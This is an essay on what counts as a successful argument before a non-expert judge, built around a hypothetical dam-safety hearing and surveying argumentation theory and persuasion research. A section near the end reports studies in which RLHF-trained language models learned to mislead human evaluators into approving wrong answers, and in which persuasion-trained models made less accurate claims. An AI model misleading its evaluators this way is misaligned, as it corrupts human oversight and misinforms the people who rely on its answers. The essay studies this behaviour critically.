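# What counts as a successful argument when the judge is not an expert

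## What does it mean for an argument to succeed?

Scholars of argumentation, who include philosophers, lawyers, psychologists and students of rhetoric, disagree about what makes an argument successful. Some look at whether it changed the listener's mind. Others ask whether it would have changed the mind of an ideally reasonable listener, or whether it exposed a contradiction in what the other side believes. The choice between these standards matters most when whoever settles the dispute cannot assess the subject. Jurors are often in that position when two expert witnesses disagree, and so is a person who has to decide which of two AI systems is right about a question beyond their competence.

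### Arguments and the people around them

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Argument and Argumentation* (2021) defines an argument as a structure in which premises support a conclusion. Argumentation is the activity of producing and exchanging such reasons, usually because somebody doubts or disagrees. An argument is valid if its conclusion cannot be false while its premises are true. It is sound if it is valid and its premises are true. A valid argument can therefore have false premises, as in "All engineers are infallible; she is an engineer; therefore she is infallible."

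In a hypothetical town council hearing, two engineers disagree about whether the town's dam is safe. The defender says it is, and the critic says it isn't. Nobody on the council knows anything about dams. During the hearing, the defender says both that seepage (water passing through and under the dam) is within limits and that it exceeds them.

In this hearing, the arguer is whoever is putting forward an argument at a given moment. The target is the person, body of beliefs, or theory that the arguer wants to change. The audience is everyone who listens, including townspeople in the gallery who have no vote. The judge is whoever decides which side has won, in this case the council. The council is a non-expert judge because it cannot assess the disputed premises from its own knowledge.

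The judge and the target of an argument are sometimes the same people. When the defender tells the council that the foundations are solid, the council is both. But when the critic points out that the defender has said two incompatible things about seepage, the target is the defender's position, and the council only has to decide whether the criticism succeeds. Debaters routinely direct arguments at one person to persuade another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports one explanation of fallacies on which they are meant to fool bystanders rather than the person under attack. Somebody who misrepresents an opponent's view can hardly expect the opponent to be fooled, but bystanders who missed the details might be.

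### Why soundness is not enough

Soundness is the obvious candidate for the standard a successful argument must meet. It is the standard used in formal logic, and a sound argument never has a false conclusion.

For any claim C, the argument "C, therefore C" is valid, because the premise and the conclusion are the same claim, so one cannot be true while the other is false. If C is true, the argument is also sound. Every true claim therefore has a sound one-line argument for it, and whichever engineer is right about the dam already has one. This doesn't help the council, because to find out whether "the dam is safe, therefore the dam is safe" is sound, the councillors would first have to find out whether the dam is safe, which is what they wanted the argument to show.

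A longer argument can avoid circularity and still give a listener no reason to believe its conclusion. Hu's *Must a Successful Argument Convert an Ideal Audience?* uses the example of Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Mathematicians who work through the proof gain a reason to believe the theorem. Politicians who cannot follow it get no such reason from the proof itself, though they may sensibly take the mathematicians' word. Hu, however, finds it counterintuitive to call the proof unsuccessful for the politicians merely because they cannot follow it, and he worries that people would use such a standard to dismiss anything difficult. Both reactions seem right, but about different things, since the proof has no defect and the politicians have gained nothing by hearing it.

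Soundness is also too strict a requirement. Most arguments engineers can give about a dam are inductive, meaning that their conclusions go beyond the past observations that support them. For example, an engineer might argue that the dam will probably hold this winter because its readings have been steady for thirty years. The conclusion could be false even if every reading is accurate, so the argument is not valid and therefore not sound. It may still be a good reason to leave the dam alone.

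### Truth, knowledge and acceptance

The philosopher Charles Hamblin organized these complaints in *Fallacies* (1970), a book that helped to revive the study of bad arguments. He asked how people appraise an argument rather than what an argument is. Course notes from McMaster University lay out his three sets of criteria. The alethic set (from the Greek word for truth) requires true premises and a conclusion that follows from them reasonably immediately. The epistemic set requires that the people involved know the premises are true and that the conclusion follow clearly. The dialectical set requires only that the listener accept the premises and that kind of step from premises to conclusion, whether or not the premises are true or known to be true.

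Unlike the alethic set, the epistemic and dialectical sets also place a requirement on the conclusion. Without the argument, the conclusion must be in doubt (epistemic), or the listener must not yet accept it (dialectical). This rules out "C, therefore C", because the premise and conclusion are the same claim, and nobody can know a claim while doubting it or accept it while not accepting it.

The reason to require premises that are known, rather than merely true, is that true premises can be useless to the person addressed. *Reductionism in Fallacy Theory* (1998) treats it as a fallacy in its own right to present true premises that the addressee does not know to be true. On its account, the argument may be good even though the arguer has used it badly.

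Hamblin went further, from knowledge to acceptance, because people in practice reason from less than knowledge. Suppose one speaker wants to convince another of T and discovers that the other already accepts S. The speaker can argue "S, therefore T" whether or not S and T are true, and by the listener's standards this is a good argument. Hamblin expected purists to accuse him of selling out, and he answered that convincing people is one of the purposes of argument, whether logicians like it or not. Threats and hypnotism can also convince people, and they may fall outside logic, but someone who reasons from what the other person concedes is still arguing, and can do it well or badly.

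The acceptance that counts is "acceptance by the party the argument is aimed at", a phrase Johnson quotes in *Wittgenstein's Influence On Hamblin's Concept Of 'Dialectical'* (2010). Hamblin thought that truth and validity are concepts for onlookers. This is awkward to apply to the town council, which is an onlooker to the engineers' dispute but cannot tell what is true.

Several writers think Hamblin conceded too much. *The Problem of Truth for Theories of Argument* (1998) defends the old requirement that premises be true, on the ground that acceptability is a weak enough standard to encourage an unhealthy relativism. Allen (1998) argues in *Should We Assess the Basic Premises of an Argument for Truth* that true premises make an argument good in one sense and acceptable premises make it good in another. Allen's proposal fits the dam example better than requiring only truth or only acceptability.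 If the defender persuades the council with a false premise about the foundations that every councillor accepts, the argument seems to have succeeded in one way, though it is even clearer that something went wrong.

### Logical, dialectical and rhetorical success

Hamblin's criteria mostly concern the standing of premises and inferences. Cohen (2001), in *Evaluating arguments and making meta-arguments*, evaluates the whole exchange along three dimensions. An argument succeeds logically, and is called cogent, if its premises are acceptable, relevant to the conclusion, and sufficient to support it. It succeeds dialectically if the arguer has satisfactorily answered the objections and questions that others raised. Rhetorical success concerns the effect on the audience, and in a contest it means winning.

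None of these guarantees another, so eight combinations are possible, and Cohen thinks a courtroom can supply examples of them all. Jurors may acquit even if the defence hasn't answered their objections, because the standard for a criminal conviction is high. They may convict while parts of the prosecutor's case still confuse them. Cohen's definition of dialectical success only requires an arguer to meet the objections that somebody raises, so a weak critic can make a poor case look complete, and a judge who doesn't know the subject may not know which questions nobody asked.

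Cohen argues that the audience is not always to blame when a good argument loses or a bad one wins. His example is a "proof" that 1 = 0. The proof must contain an error, but suppose the error is subtle and the listener, after raising every objection they can think of, fails to find it. The arguer has answered every objection, yet the listener still refuses to believe that 1 = 0, and is obviously right to. They reason roughly that the argument seems cogent but its conclusion is unreasonable, and since cogent arguments do not lead to unreasonable conclusions, there must be a flaw somewhere. Cohen admits that anyone can make this move against any argument. He thinks it is rational at least where the question is already closed, as it is with 1 = 0. In his view it is less rational the more weakly the listener holds the belief under attack, so a council with no settled view about its dam would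 have little justification for using it.

An argument can also do well on every count and still be unsatisfactory. Cohen's later paper *You Cannot Judge an Argument by its Closure* (2022) describes a parent who gets a child to bed by explaining that Santa Claus is watching to see who is naughty. The child objects that staying up late isn't naughty, since the parent does it all the time. The parent replies that the naughty part is not listening to one's parents, and the child gives in. The premises are relevant, sufficient and acceptable to the child, the parent has met the objection, and nobody has used force. Cohen still doesn't consider this a model of good argument, because the parent does not believe the premises, exploits the child's ignorance and does nothing to reduce it. An expert addressing laypeople could exploit their ignorance in the same way.

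### Three families of test

Most proposals about success fall into one of three families. The labels below are for convenience, and authors use their own.

| Family | An argument succeeds if | What one checks |
|---|---|---|
| Actual-target test | the real people addressed come to accept its conclusion (bare persuasion), or do so for good reasons (rational persuasion) | Real listeners |
| Possible-target test | some possible audience, usually an idealised one, would accept its conclusion | Imagined listeners |
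| Inconsistency test | it shows that claims the target accepts cannot all be true together | The target's own claims |

Other classifications group these views differently. Hu groups the philosophers Richard Feldman, Alvin Goldman and Christoph Lumer with Peter van Inwagen, because all four want the listener to gain a rational belief or knowledge. He contrasts them with a rhetorical approach, in which the goal is only to persuade, and a consensus approach, in which the goal is agreement among everyone involved. In the table, Feldman, Goldman and Lumer belong in the first row because they have real listeners in mind, while van Inwagen belongs in the second because his listeners are imaginary. The philosopher Graham Oppy's conception of argument belongs in the third row.

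### How much a pass tells the judge

Whatever test the council adopts, what it should conclude when an argument passes depends on how often arguments for true conclusions pass and how often arguments for false conclusions pass. The first rate divided by the second is the likelihood ratio. The odds that the conclusion is true after a pass equal the odds before the test multiplied by this ratio.

The choice of test can greatly affect how much a pass should raise a judge's confidence. Suppose there are 100 true conclusions and 100 false ones, so the odds start out even. A lenient test passes 70 of the true ones and 60 of the false ones. Of the 130 that pass, 70 are true, so a pass raises the judge's confidence only from 50% to 54%. The likelihood ratio is 70/60, or about 1.2. A strict test passes only 50 of the true conclusions but just 5 of the false ones. Of the 55 that pass, 50 are true,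 so a pass raises the judge's confidence to 91%, and the likelihood ratio is 50/5, or 10.

The lenient test passes more true conclusions, but a pass on it is almost worthless as evidence because it passes false conclusions nearly as often. The strict test rejects half of the true conclusions, so failing it is only weak evidence that a conclusion is false. Of the 145 conclusions that fail, 50 are true, so the judge should still give a failed conclusion a 34% chance of being true. The judge's final confidence should also depend on the starting odds. If the judge initially gives a claim a 10% chance of being true, passing the strict test raises that to about 53%, and passing the lenient test raises it to about 11%.

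These rates have to be estimated by experiment, because they don't follow from the definition of a test. The experimenter needs a collection of disputes whose right answers the experimenter knows and the judge doesn't.

All this assumes that success should be connected to truth, which some authors deny. Žagar (2021), building on Hamblin, claims in *Four Critical Essays on Argumentation* that argumentation "has no necessary link with truth or falsity". Some consensus theorists hold that people argue to coordinate with each other, which does not require them to be right. *The Concept of an Argument* goes further and denies that all arguments share a purpose, whether to justify or to persuade.

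On the other side, Lumer, in *The Epistemic, Epistemological Theory of Argument*, holds that the standard output of an argument is a belief justified by criteria that ensure it is true or at least close to the truth. Siegel (2023), in *Arguing with Arguments*, is more conciliatory. He thinks people can legitimately evaluate arguments in several ways, including by their persuasive effect, partly because "argument" can mean a set of propositions, an act of speech or a whole exchange. But he gives priority to whether the premises make it rational to believe the conclusion.

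Siegel's ordering is persuasive in the case of the dam. A council that unites behind the wrong engineer has coordinated, but it either still has an unsafe dam above the town or has spent its budget repairing a safe one. The consensus theorists have a better case when the same council is deciding where to put a playground.

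## Is it enough that the audience changes its mind?

If the council enters the hearing undecided and leaves believing that the dam is safe, the defender's arguments have had the effect the defender wanted. The actual-target test counts such a change in real listeners as success. Its weak and strong versions differ on whether the listeners need good reasons for the change.

### Bare persuasion

The weak version, bare persuasion, requires only that listeners come to believe the conclusion. Lumer (2005) attributes this aim to rhetorical theories of argument, in which the purpose of arguing is to cause or strengthen the listener's belief. He later counts Hamblin among these theorists, presumably because Hamblin thought it enough for the listener to accept the premises.

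Even a test this permissive needs a limit, or a speaker could pass it by having a pleasant voice. In *Meta-regresses and the limits of persuasive argumentation*, Melchior (2024) defines persuasion by argument as requiring that the hearer understand the argument and believe the conclusion because of the argument's content. He separates this from "persuasion via trust", in which the hearer believes a claim simply because the speaker made it. The distinction is hard to apply to the dam hearing. Suppose an engineer gives the council a technical argument that the foundations are solid, and the councillors believe it because an engineer said so. Someone who saw only the vote couldn't tell that her argument had made no difference.

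Judging arguments by their audience is more defensible than the label "bare persuasion" suggests. Tindale, in *The Philosophy Of Argument And Audience Reception*, complains that people first meet arguments as lists of statements, cut off from their speakers and audiences. In practice, he argues, the audience supplies much of the content, because a speaker who wants to persuade has to work in the audience's terms. One of his examples is Barack Obama's speech in Springfield, Illinois, announcing his run for president. Obama answered objections before anyone could raise them. He wasn't from Illinois, so he explained how he came to work there, and he was inexperienced, so he said he had seen enough of Washington to know it had to change. Someone who evaluated the speech without knowing its listeners' worries would miss the point of much of it.

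Tindale's view is less extreme than the claim that any argument that wins is a good one. He criticizes people who try to win by any means they can, and he thinks argument should also help people explore and understand what divides them.

The main objection to the pure version goes back to Plato. Speakers who aim only at belief will often produce false beliefs, and people then act on them. Lumer endorses this objection, though he allows that bare persuasion is sometimes useful, for instance to talk a suicide bomber out of an attack when there is no time for a proper argument. He also points out that such persuasion often works only because the listener thinks the process is rational. If so, bare persuasion depends on people generally expecting arguments to give them real reasons.

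### Rational persuasion

Richard Feldman, Alvin Goldman and Lumer all defend a stronger requirement, that the audience must gain knowledge or at least a justified belief, though their conditions differ in important ways.

Feldman (1994), whose definition Hu quotes, says an argument is good for a particular person if that person is justified in believing all its premises together, is justified in believing that the premises are properly connected to the conclusion, and has no defeater, meaning further information that removes the argument's support. For example, thirty years of steady readings may justify a councillor in believing that the dam will hold, until she learns that the gauge has been stuck for most of that time.

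Goldman (1999) sets conditions for a whole audience, and two of them come in degrees. At least some members must not already believe the conclusion, and the fewer who believe it the better. At least some must also find all the premises credible, and the more the better. Hu adds that Goldman also requires the speaker to believe the premises and the conclusion. This would exclude Cohen's bedtime argument about Santa Claus. That argument meets every condition on the listener's side, but the parent making it doesn't believe it.

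Lumer's conditions concern how an argument fits the hearer's situation. The hearer must not already be sufficiently convinced, the argument must be strong enough for the hearer's purposes, and it must take into account everything relevant that the hearer knows. Judging strength by purpose seems right for the council, because an argument strong enough to settle where to hold the summer fair may be far too weak to settle whether people can safely live below a dam.

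Hu summarizes this family of views by saying that an argument which fails to persuade its addressee is not good, but this doesn't fit Feldman's view, at least on the definition Hu quotes. That definition concerns what the person is *justified* in believing, and people often don't believe what they are justified in believing. A councillor who understands a good argument but refuses to accept it out of spite can still satisfy all three of Feldman's conditions, so the argument would be good for her even though it didn't persuade her. Rational persuasion can therefore mean either that the listener comes to believe the conclusion for good reasons, or only that the argument puts the listener in a position to do so.

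### Why anyone would want this test

The first argument for the test is that people argue to achieve something, so it makes sense to judge arguments by whether they achieve it. But people argue for many purposes. Ballantyne's *The Fog of Debate* cites the eighteenth-century physicist Georg Christoph Lichtenberg, who said he had given up on convincing anyone through books and wrote instead to annoy his opponents and encourage his own side.

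In *The Epistemological Theory of Argument*, Lumer says that the criteria for good arguments should fit one standard function, which is to lead an attentive, open-minded addressee to justified belief. He grants that an argument can also impress or bore people, but defends his choice of function as useful. People need true beliefs to plan successfully, and the premises of a good argument list what somebody would have to check to find out whether the conclusion is acceptable. Presenting the argument guides the listener through those checks, so the listener doesn't have to find them alone.

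A listener who has gone through the checks also remembers some of them, and Lumer thinks this memory helps when beliefs turn out to conflict and people have to decide which one to give up and what else depended on it. Suppose the council accepts, because of the seepage readings, that the dam is safe, and a year later learns that the instrument was faulty. Councillors who remember why they believed this know to reopen the question, while councillors who were merely won over by the defender's confidence have no reason to connect the faulty instrument with the dam's safety.

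The second argument is that success is observable, since anyone can ask the councillors what they think before and after the hearing. But this is mainly true of bare persuasion. To establish rational persuasion, an observer would also have to find out why the councillors changed their minds and whether their reasons were good, and judging those reasons may require as much knowledge of dams as settling the original dispute. Huss (2005) makes a related complaint, that theories built around justified belief give people less advice they can use while arguing than theories built around consensus do.

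Lumer holds that a deductive argument can rationally convince an addressee only if the addressee knows that the premises are true. An argument that relies directly on the disputed premises therefore cannot rationally persuade a non-expert judge. The engineers would have to support those premises with something the council does know, or with evidence that one of the engineers is trustworthy. Feldman's wording is less strict, since the council might be justified in believing a premise on an expert's word, but this helps little when another expert denies the premise.

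### Successful for whom?

Hu's complaint about Wiles's proof, that it would succeed for mathematicians and fail for politicians, applies to both versions of the test. Hu calls this "Ahistorical Relativism" and illustrates it by imagining a valid, non-circular argument with true premises presented to two groups. The first group justifiably accepts the premises and comes to believe the conclusion. The second thinks some of the premises are false and is not persuaded. According to the test, the argument succeeds for the first group and fails for the second, and there is no further question about whether it is successful. Hu also cites Siegel's argument that relativism about reasons would undermine the teaching of critical thinking, because teachers could no longer claim that the standards students learn are better than the ones they arrived with.

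One reply is that an argument's success is always relative to a person. *Limits of truth* (2005) argues that every evaluation of an argument depends on the evaluator's situation and background knowledge, and sometimes on their values. This kind of relativity is ordinary. Even faultless assembly instructions in Portuguese are useless to someone who reads only Dutch.

The comparison also shows that the reply leaves something out, because we want to be able to say that the instructions are faultless. Lumer's recent account allows for this by separating an argument's validity from its adequacy for an addressee. He uses "argumentatively valid" more broadly than logicians use "valid". A deductive argument is valid in his sense if its premises are true, they imply the conclusion, and at least one person justifiably accepts the premises without yet justifiably accepting the conclusion. Adequacy depends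 on the addressee, who must be attentive and open-minded, know the premises, not already know the conclusion, and find the steps direct enough to grasp.

On this account, Wiles's proof can be valid in Lumer's sense but inadequate for the politicians. This seems to answer Hu's objection, but by giving up part of the actual-target test. Whether the premises are true doesn't depend on the audience, and an onlooker can't establish it by watching anyone's reaction.

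Relativism also wouldn't justify dismissing difficult arguments, though Hu fears people would use it that way. Someone who can't follow any advanced mathematics will be unmoved by correct proofs about as often as by subtly broken ones, so their being unmoved by a particular proof is no evidence against its conclusion. They can truthfully say "This argument isn't good for me" without having any reason to think the argument is bad.

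A separate problem is that listeners may be lazy or irrational. Hu thinks it absurd to blame an argument because its listeners couldn't be bothered to think, which is partly why he turns to an ideal audience. Defenders of real audiences can avoid the absurdity more simply, either by using Feldman's conditions, which don't require the listener to cooperate, or by following Lumer and applying the test only to listeners who are paying attention.

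Melchior points out that two people can attend closely to an argument, agree on every premise, and still disagree about whether the premises support the conclusion. Suppose a councillor accepts that the dam's readings have been steady for thirty years but thinks this is no evidence about next winter. The argument's defender could offer a second argument, that long records are usually a good guide to the near future. But the councillor would also have to agree that its premises support its conclusion, and if she doesn't, the defender needs a third. Melchior concludes that persuasion by argument requires prior agreement about which arguments are rational, and that people cannot in general reach this agreement by arguing, because the attempt leads to an infinite regress.

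His claim is about people who follow their own standards. They believe the conclusion of any argument that they consider rational and whose premises they accept. If their standards are bad, a fallacy can persuade them even when they follow those standards correctly. A judge's sincerity and consistency therefore don't guarantee that the judge responds to good arguments.

### The fog of debate

So far it has been possible to assume that everyone knows whether an argument has persuaded its audience and why. Ballantyne thinks arguers are often badly wrong about this. He calls their situation the "fog of debate", after the "fog of war" in which commanders lack reliable information about the enemy. Four conditions have to hold, in large part, for the fog to be absent:

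- **Standpoint.** The arguer accurately estimates what the audience thinks beforehand.
- **Comprehension.** The audience understands the argument.
- **Force.** The audience is justified in accepting the conclusion once it understands the argument.
- **Feedback.** The arguer correctly interprets how the audience reacts.

Attempts to argue from an opponent's standpoint fail because people misjudge their opponents. Ballantyne describes a study of English professors in California in the early 1990s who disagreed about the literary canon. Traditionalists and revisionists both exaggerated their differences and underestimated how much they agreed about which books to put on an introductory syllabus. In another study, the partisans with the least accurate views of their opponents were those who identified most strongly with their own side and did the most to persuade others.

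Listeners often fail to understand an argument because speakers almost never give a complete one. They give what the philosopher John Pollock called argument sketches, in which they claim that one thing follows from another without going through the steps. An expert can fill in the gaps and may not notice them. A listener with different background knowledge may mistake a gap for a flaw in the argument, or may fill it with something silly. Informed people find it hard to imagine an uninformed point of view, which psychologists call the "curse of knowledge", so an engineer may be a poor judge of whether the council has understood.

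An audience that understands an argument may still have good grounds to reject it, because its members have different evidence from the arguer. Arguers have trouble noticing this because people tend to judge what others should believe by asking what they themselves would believe in that position. An author who finds an argument compelling will therefore expect it to compel everyone.

The failures of Feedback most weaken the claim that persuasion is observable. Listeners pretend to agree to be polite or to get away, and pretend to disagree to save face. They also say things like "that's interesting", which an arguer who already thinks the argument is strong will take as a success. In one experiment, people explained somebody's behaviour differently depending on whether the questionnaire's letterhead identified the researcher as a social scientist or a personality psychologist. They apparently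 gave the kind of answer they thought the researcher wanted.

A formal vote removes some of this uncertainty, since the council has to commit itself in public, but it doesn't show whether the councillors understood the winning argument or what moved them. The uncertainty makes an arguer's own impression of having succeeded weak evidence. It doesn't refute the actual-target test as a definition of success, because an argument could succeed without anyone knowing it.

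### Do good arguments persuade more?

Bare persuasion would be a workable substitute for rational persuasion if listeners reliably preferred good arguments to bad ones, but whether they do is an empirical question.

O'Keefe (2002), in *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct*, asked whether arguing responsibly makes arguers less persuasive. He drew on meta-analyses, which combine the effects found in many experiments. In each experiment, people received messages that differed in some feature, such as whether a public service announcement about AIDS explicitly recommended condoms.

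| What the message did | Compared with | Studies | Correlation with persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated its conclusion | Leaving it unstated | 17 | about .10 |
| Stated its conclusion in detail | Stating it in general terms | 18 | about .10 |
| Identified its sources | Not identifying them | 13 | about .07 |
| Spelled out its supporting arguments | Leaving them incomplete | 18 | about .14 |
| Raised objections and refuted them | Ignoring objections | 42 | .08 |
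| Raised objections without refuting them | Ignoring objections | 65 | -.05 |

These effects are small. If half of the listeners hear each version of a message and half of all listeners are persuaded, a correlation of .10 means that the better version persuaded 55% of its listeners and the other version 45%. Still, the first five rows all favour responsible arguing, and the benefit of stating a conclusion didn't depend on how educated the listeners were or which side they started on. O'Keefe concludes that, at least for these basic practices, persuaders don't have to choose between arguing well and arguing effectively. He doesn't claim that arguing responsibly is always more persuasive or that dishonest tactics never work.

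The last row of the table fits this conclusion less well than O'Keefe suggests. He thinks a speaker who mentions an objection without refuting it has evaded the duty to defend a position, so it doesn't trouble him that such speakers persuade fewer people. But he also says that ignoring objections altogether is perhaps worse, and in these studies it was more persuasive. An engineer who tells the council about a problem she can't yet explain is being honest, but these studies suggest she would be slightly more persuasive if she didn't mention it.

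A larger limitation is that both sides can use all of these practices. The defender and the critic can each state a clear conclusion, cite sources and refute objections, even though one of them is wrong about the dam. The experiments measured whether arguing more responsibly makes a message more persuasive, but not whether true conclusions persuade more often than false ones. A judge would need to know that to estimate a likelihood ratio.

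O'Keefe reports that strong arguments generally persuade better than weak ones, and that their advantage grows when listeners think harder about the message. Researchers usually produce this effect by making the topic personally relevant, which is encouraging for a council whose members live below the dam. However, knowledge of the topic also affects how much people think about a message, and non-experts lack that knowledge. O'Keefe also cautions that the definition of argument quality in this research is complicated.

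### Evidence from people who wanted to be argued with

Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia (2026), in *Change My View?*, studied arguments outside the laboratory, on the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView. People there post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes the poster's mind, the poster awards it a "delta", so the poster is both the target of the arguments and their judge. The data cover 3,051 original posts and 293,297 comments by 34,911 people.

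The researchers cut each discussion off at a random point and asked a language model, Llama 3, to forecast whether the poster would eventually award a delta. Language models also labelled the replies according to ten rhetorical strategies, which the researchers had refined from about 1,700 short descriptions. They then used a logistic regression to estimate how each strategy was related to success, taking the forecast into account. A positive coefficient means the strategy predicts more deltas.

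| Strategy | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Conceding and compromising | +0.86 |
| Building empathy and rapport | +0.39 |
| Establishing credibility | +0.07 (not significant) |
| Emotional appeals | +0.02 (not significant) |
| Logical reasoning and evidence | -0.16 |
| Challenging assumptions | -0.37 |
| Deflecting | -0.48 |

The other three strategies had small negative coefficients that were not statistically significant. The coefficients don't correspond to fixed changes in the odds of success, because the model allows a strategy's effect to vary with the forecast.

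One poster argued that a well-paid job you dislike is better than an enjoyable job that pays less. Two replies made roughly the same criticism, but only one succeeded. The unsuccessful reply began by telling the poster what was wrong with this reasoning. The successful one began by agreeing that more money would make people happier up to a point, then argued that beyond that point loving your work matters more.

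The data in the table are too weak to show that evidence backfires. The label "logical reasoning and evidence" may cover replies that merely mention evidence as well as those that use it effectively, and humans checked only a limited sample of the labels. The researchers haven't controlled for reply length or topic, and polite people may be more persuasive anyway. The forecasts also scored slightly worse than the reference forecast, even after the researchers rescaled them, so beating them is not a demanding standard.

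Another version of the paper, Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia's *Change My View*, offers an explanation for why concessions might work. People interpret evidence through background beliefs, for example about whether a source is reliable. Call the background belief M and the disputed claim P. Suppose two people agree about how likely P is if M is true and how likely it is if M is false, and disagree only about M. After they see some evidence that bears on P only through M, their disagreement about P is

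[Pr(P given M) − Pr(P given not-M)] × (their remaining disagreement about M).

According to the paper, a speaker's concession brings the two sides closer on M, and the evidence that follows then brings them closer on P.

Narrowing the initial disagreement about M does not guarantee a proportional reduction in the later disagreement about P, although the paper says it does. If the evidence is nine times as likely when M is true as when it is false, two people who start at 90% and 50% on M end up at about 99% and 90%, which is 9 points apart. Two people who start at 30% and 10% end up at about 79% and 50%, which is 29 points apart, though they began closer together. It is still true that if one person moves toward the other, who stays put, they will disagree less after seeing the evidence than they would have otherwise, and the explanation needs only this weaker claim.

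A delta records that the poster's view changed, but nobody checked whether it improved. It is also unclear how much of the pattern applies to the council. People on r/ChangeMyView are defending their own opinions, so a challenge may make them defensive. A council with no opinion about its dam may react quite differently when one engineer attacks the other's reasoning.

### When the persuader is an AI system

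Researchers have measured persuasion and correctness together in AI systems. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers people approve of. They gave people three to ten minutes to decide whether a model's answers were correct, then compared these decisions with the known right answers. One task was answering questions about long texts, and the other was solving programming problems.

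After the training, the models convinced people more often but were not better at the tasks. People also accepted more of the wrong answers, with the false positive rate rising by 24.1% on the reading task and 18.3% on the programming task. Nobody had told the models to mislead anyone, but convincing the evaluator was an easier way to gain approval than being right. The models are now several generations old, so the figures are mainly of historical interest, but the mechanism is more general. If people approve more wrong answers without approving proportionally more right ones, their approval becomes weaker evidence that an answer is right.

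Later work studied systems deliberately made persuasive. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 participants talked with 19 language models about 707 political issues. The researchers also checked the accuracy of 466,769 of the models' claims. Additional training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and changing their instructions did so by up to 27%. Both mattered more than tailoring the message to the individual or using a larger model. The persuasive models relied heavily on packing their conversations with information, and the methods that increased persuasion also tended to make the claims less accurate.

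This doesn't show that false claims persuade better than true ones. A model that makes more claims per conversation may also make more mistakes, and the participants may have responded to the number of claims. But this distinction doesn't much help a judge who can't check the claims. A lot of evidence is normally a reason to take a speaker seriously, and here it came with lower accuracy. The participants also heard from only one AI system at a time, whereas in AI debate a second system has an incentive to point out the first one's errors.

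If a system trained to persuade helped the defender in the dam hearing but not the critic, the council might well vote for the defender, and that vote would be much weaker evidence that the dam is safe.

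## Is it enough that an ideal audience would be convinced?

Real audiences get tired, take sides and misunderstand. The possible-target test replaces them with an imaginary audience, so how demanding the test is depends entirely on the audience its author imagines.

### One possible listener

The weakest version of this standard requires only that the argument would convince some possible reasoner. Suppose someone argues that left-handed engineers build only safe dams, that a left-handed engineer built the town's dam, and that the dam is therefore safe. The argument is silly but valid. It meets the standard because we can imagine a reasoner who believes both premises but has never put them together, and who accepts the conclusion as soon as she does.

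The same recipe works for nearly every valid argument. It fails only when nobody could believe the premises, or when nobody could believe them without already believing the conclusion, as with "C, therefore C". If we change "safe" to "unsafe" in the argument about left-handed engineers, the new argument passes too. Arguments for false conclusions pass as easily as arguments for true ones, so the likelihood ratio is about 1 and the council should ignore a pass.

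Requiring the imagined reasoner to be reasonable helps less than one might expect. A reasonable person could believe the claim about left-handed engineers if she had read it in a textbook she had good reason to trust. According to Craig's *Arguing Successfully about God* (2008), Graham Oppy's *Arguing about Gods* (2006) at one point describes success as a matter of degree. The most successful arguments would or ought to persuade any reasonable person, and less successful ones only some. But Oppy also thinks it a platitude that reasonable people start from different beliefs. The more those beliefs can differ, the less the requirement of reasonableness rules out.

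### Every reasonable listener

At the other extreme, Chaïm Perelman and Lucie Olbrechts-Tyteca, in *The New Rhetoric* (1958), distinguished persuading a particular audience from convincing, which means offering arguments meant to win the assent of every reasonable person. They called this imagined public the universal audience. Nobody can poll it, because each speaker constructs it from their own idea of reasonable people, and Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca accepted that this idea varies between individuals and cultures. The defender and the critic of the dam could therefore each sincerely say that the universal audience agrees with them.

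Oppy's official standard in 2006 is similarly strict. When people have long disagreed about a claim, an argument for it succeeds only if it *ought* to persuade every reasonable person who has not yet accepted the claim. Because of the word "ought", the argument fails if even one listener can reasonably remain unconvinced, but not if a listener holds out from stubbornness. Oppy later moved to a form of the inconsistency test.

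This makes it easy to show that an argument fails, because a critic only has to find a premise that some reasonable person may reject, however probable the premise is. Craig complains that many of Oppy's objections to arguments for God's existence are of this kind. For example, Oppy points out that even if the Red Sea parted and the explanation was supernatural, a listener who doesn't already believe in God could attribute the parting to another supernatural being.

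Craig also accuses Oppy of defeating himself. People have long disagreed about what makes an argument successful, so by his own standard Oppy needs to defend that standard with an argument that ought to persuade every reasonable doubter, and he doesn't offer one. This shows that Oppy hasn't successfully argued for his standard, but the standard could still be right. Craig's example of two people, A and B, is more damaging. A gives B a sound argument from premises that both reasonably accept, and B changes his mind for good reasons. Oppy has to say that the argument may still be a failure, because other reasonable people might reject a premise. It is hard to see why those people's views should matter to what A achieved with B.

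If two competent engineers can each reasonably reject a premise of the other's argument, both arguments fail Oppy's standard, and the council is no better informed than before the hearing.

### Van Inwagen's ideal debate

Peter van Inwagen looks for something between "somebody" and "everybody". He set out his criterion in *The Problem of Evil* (2006), a book about whether the suffering in the world disproves God's existence. The book grew out of his Gifford Lectures, *The Problem of Evil and the Argument from Evil* (2002), and their published summary compares the test to an idealized debate at the Oxford Union. To test an argument for a claim p, we imagine the following:

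1. A proponent argues for p in front of an opponent. Both have the highest possible intelligence and logical skill, and both are intellectually honest.
2. The audience has the same abilities but no opinion about p and no preference for either side. These ideal agnostics do want to find out the truth.
3. Everyone has a quiet room, a blackboard and unlimited time, and will patiently follow any digression that a debater thinks necessary.
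4. The proponent presents the argument, and the opponent tries to raise doubts about it.
5. The argument succeeds if the proponent could use it to bring the agnostics to believe p.

The opponent only has to keep the agnostics undecided, not convince anyone that p is false. Van Inwagen's chapter *The Problem of Evil* (2005) illustrates how. Clarissa, a single mother, left her two small children alone late one night, and your Aunt Harriet concludes that she is unfit to raise them. You reply that perhaps one of the children fell ill and Clarissa, who has no phone or car, went to the hospital for help. You don't claim to know that this happened, but if it is a "very real possibility", Aunt Harriet's evidence doesn't prove her conclusion. A remote possibility isn't enough, which is why no lawyer tells a jury that the defendant may have a secret identical twin.

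Only the agnostics' reactions count, so the proponent may use premises that the opponent rejects. The opponent can't dismiss such a premise as begging the question and has to give the audience a reason to doubt it. Fischer and Tognazzini (2007) welcome this in *Exploring Evil and Philosophical Failure*. They say that people who write about free will often dismiss an argument because the other camp would reject one of its premises, and that nobody could make progress on a contested question under that rule.

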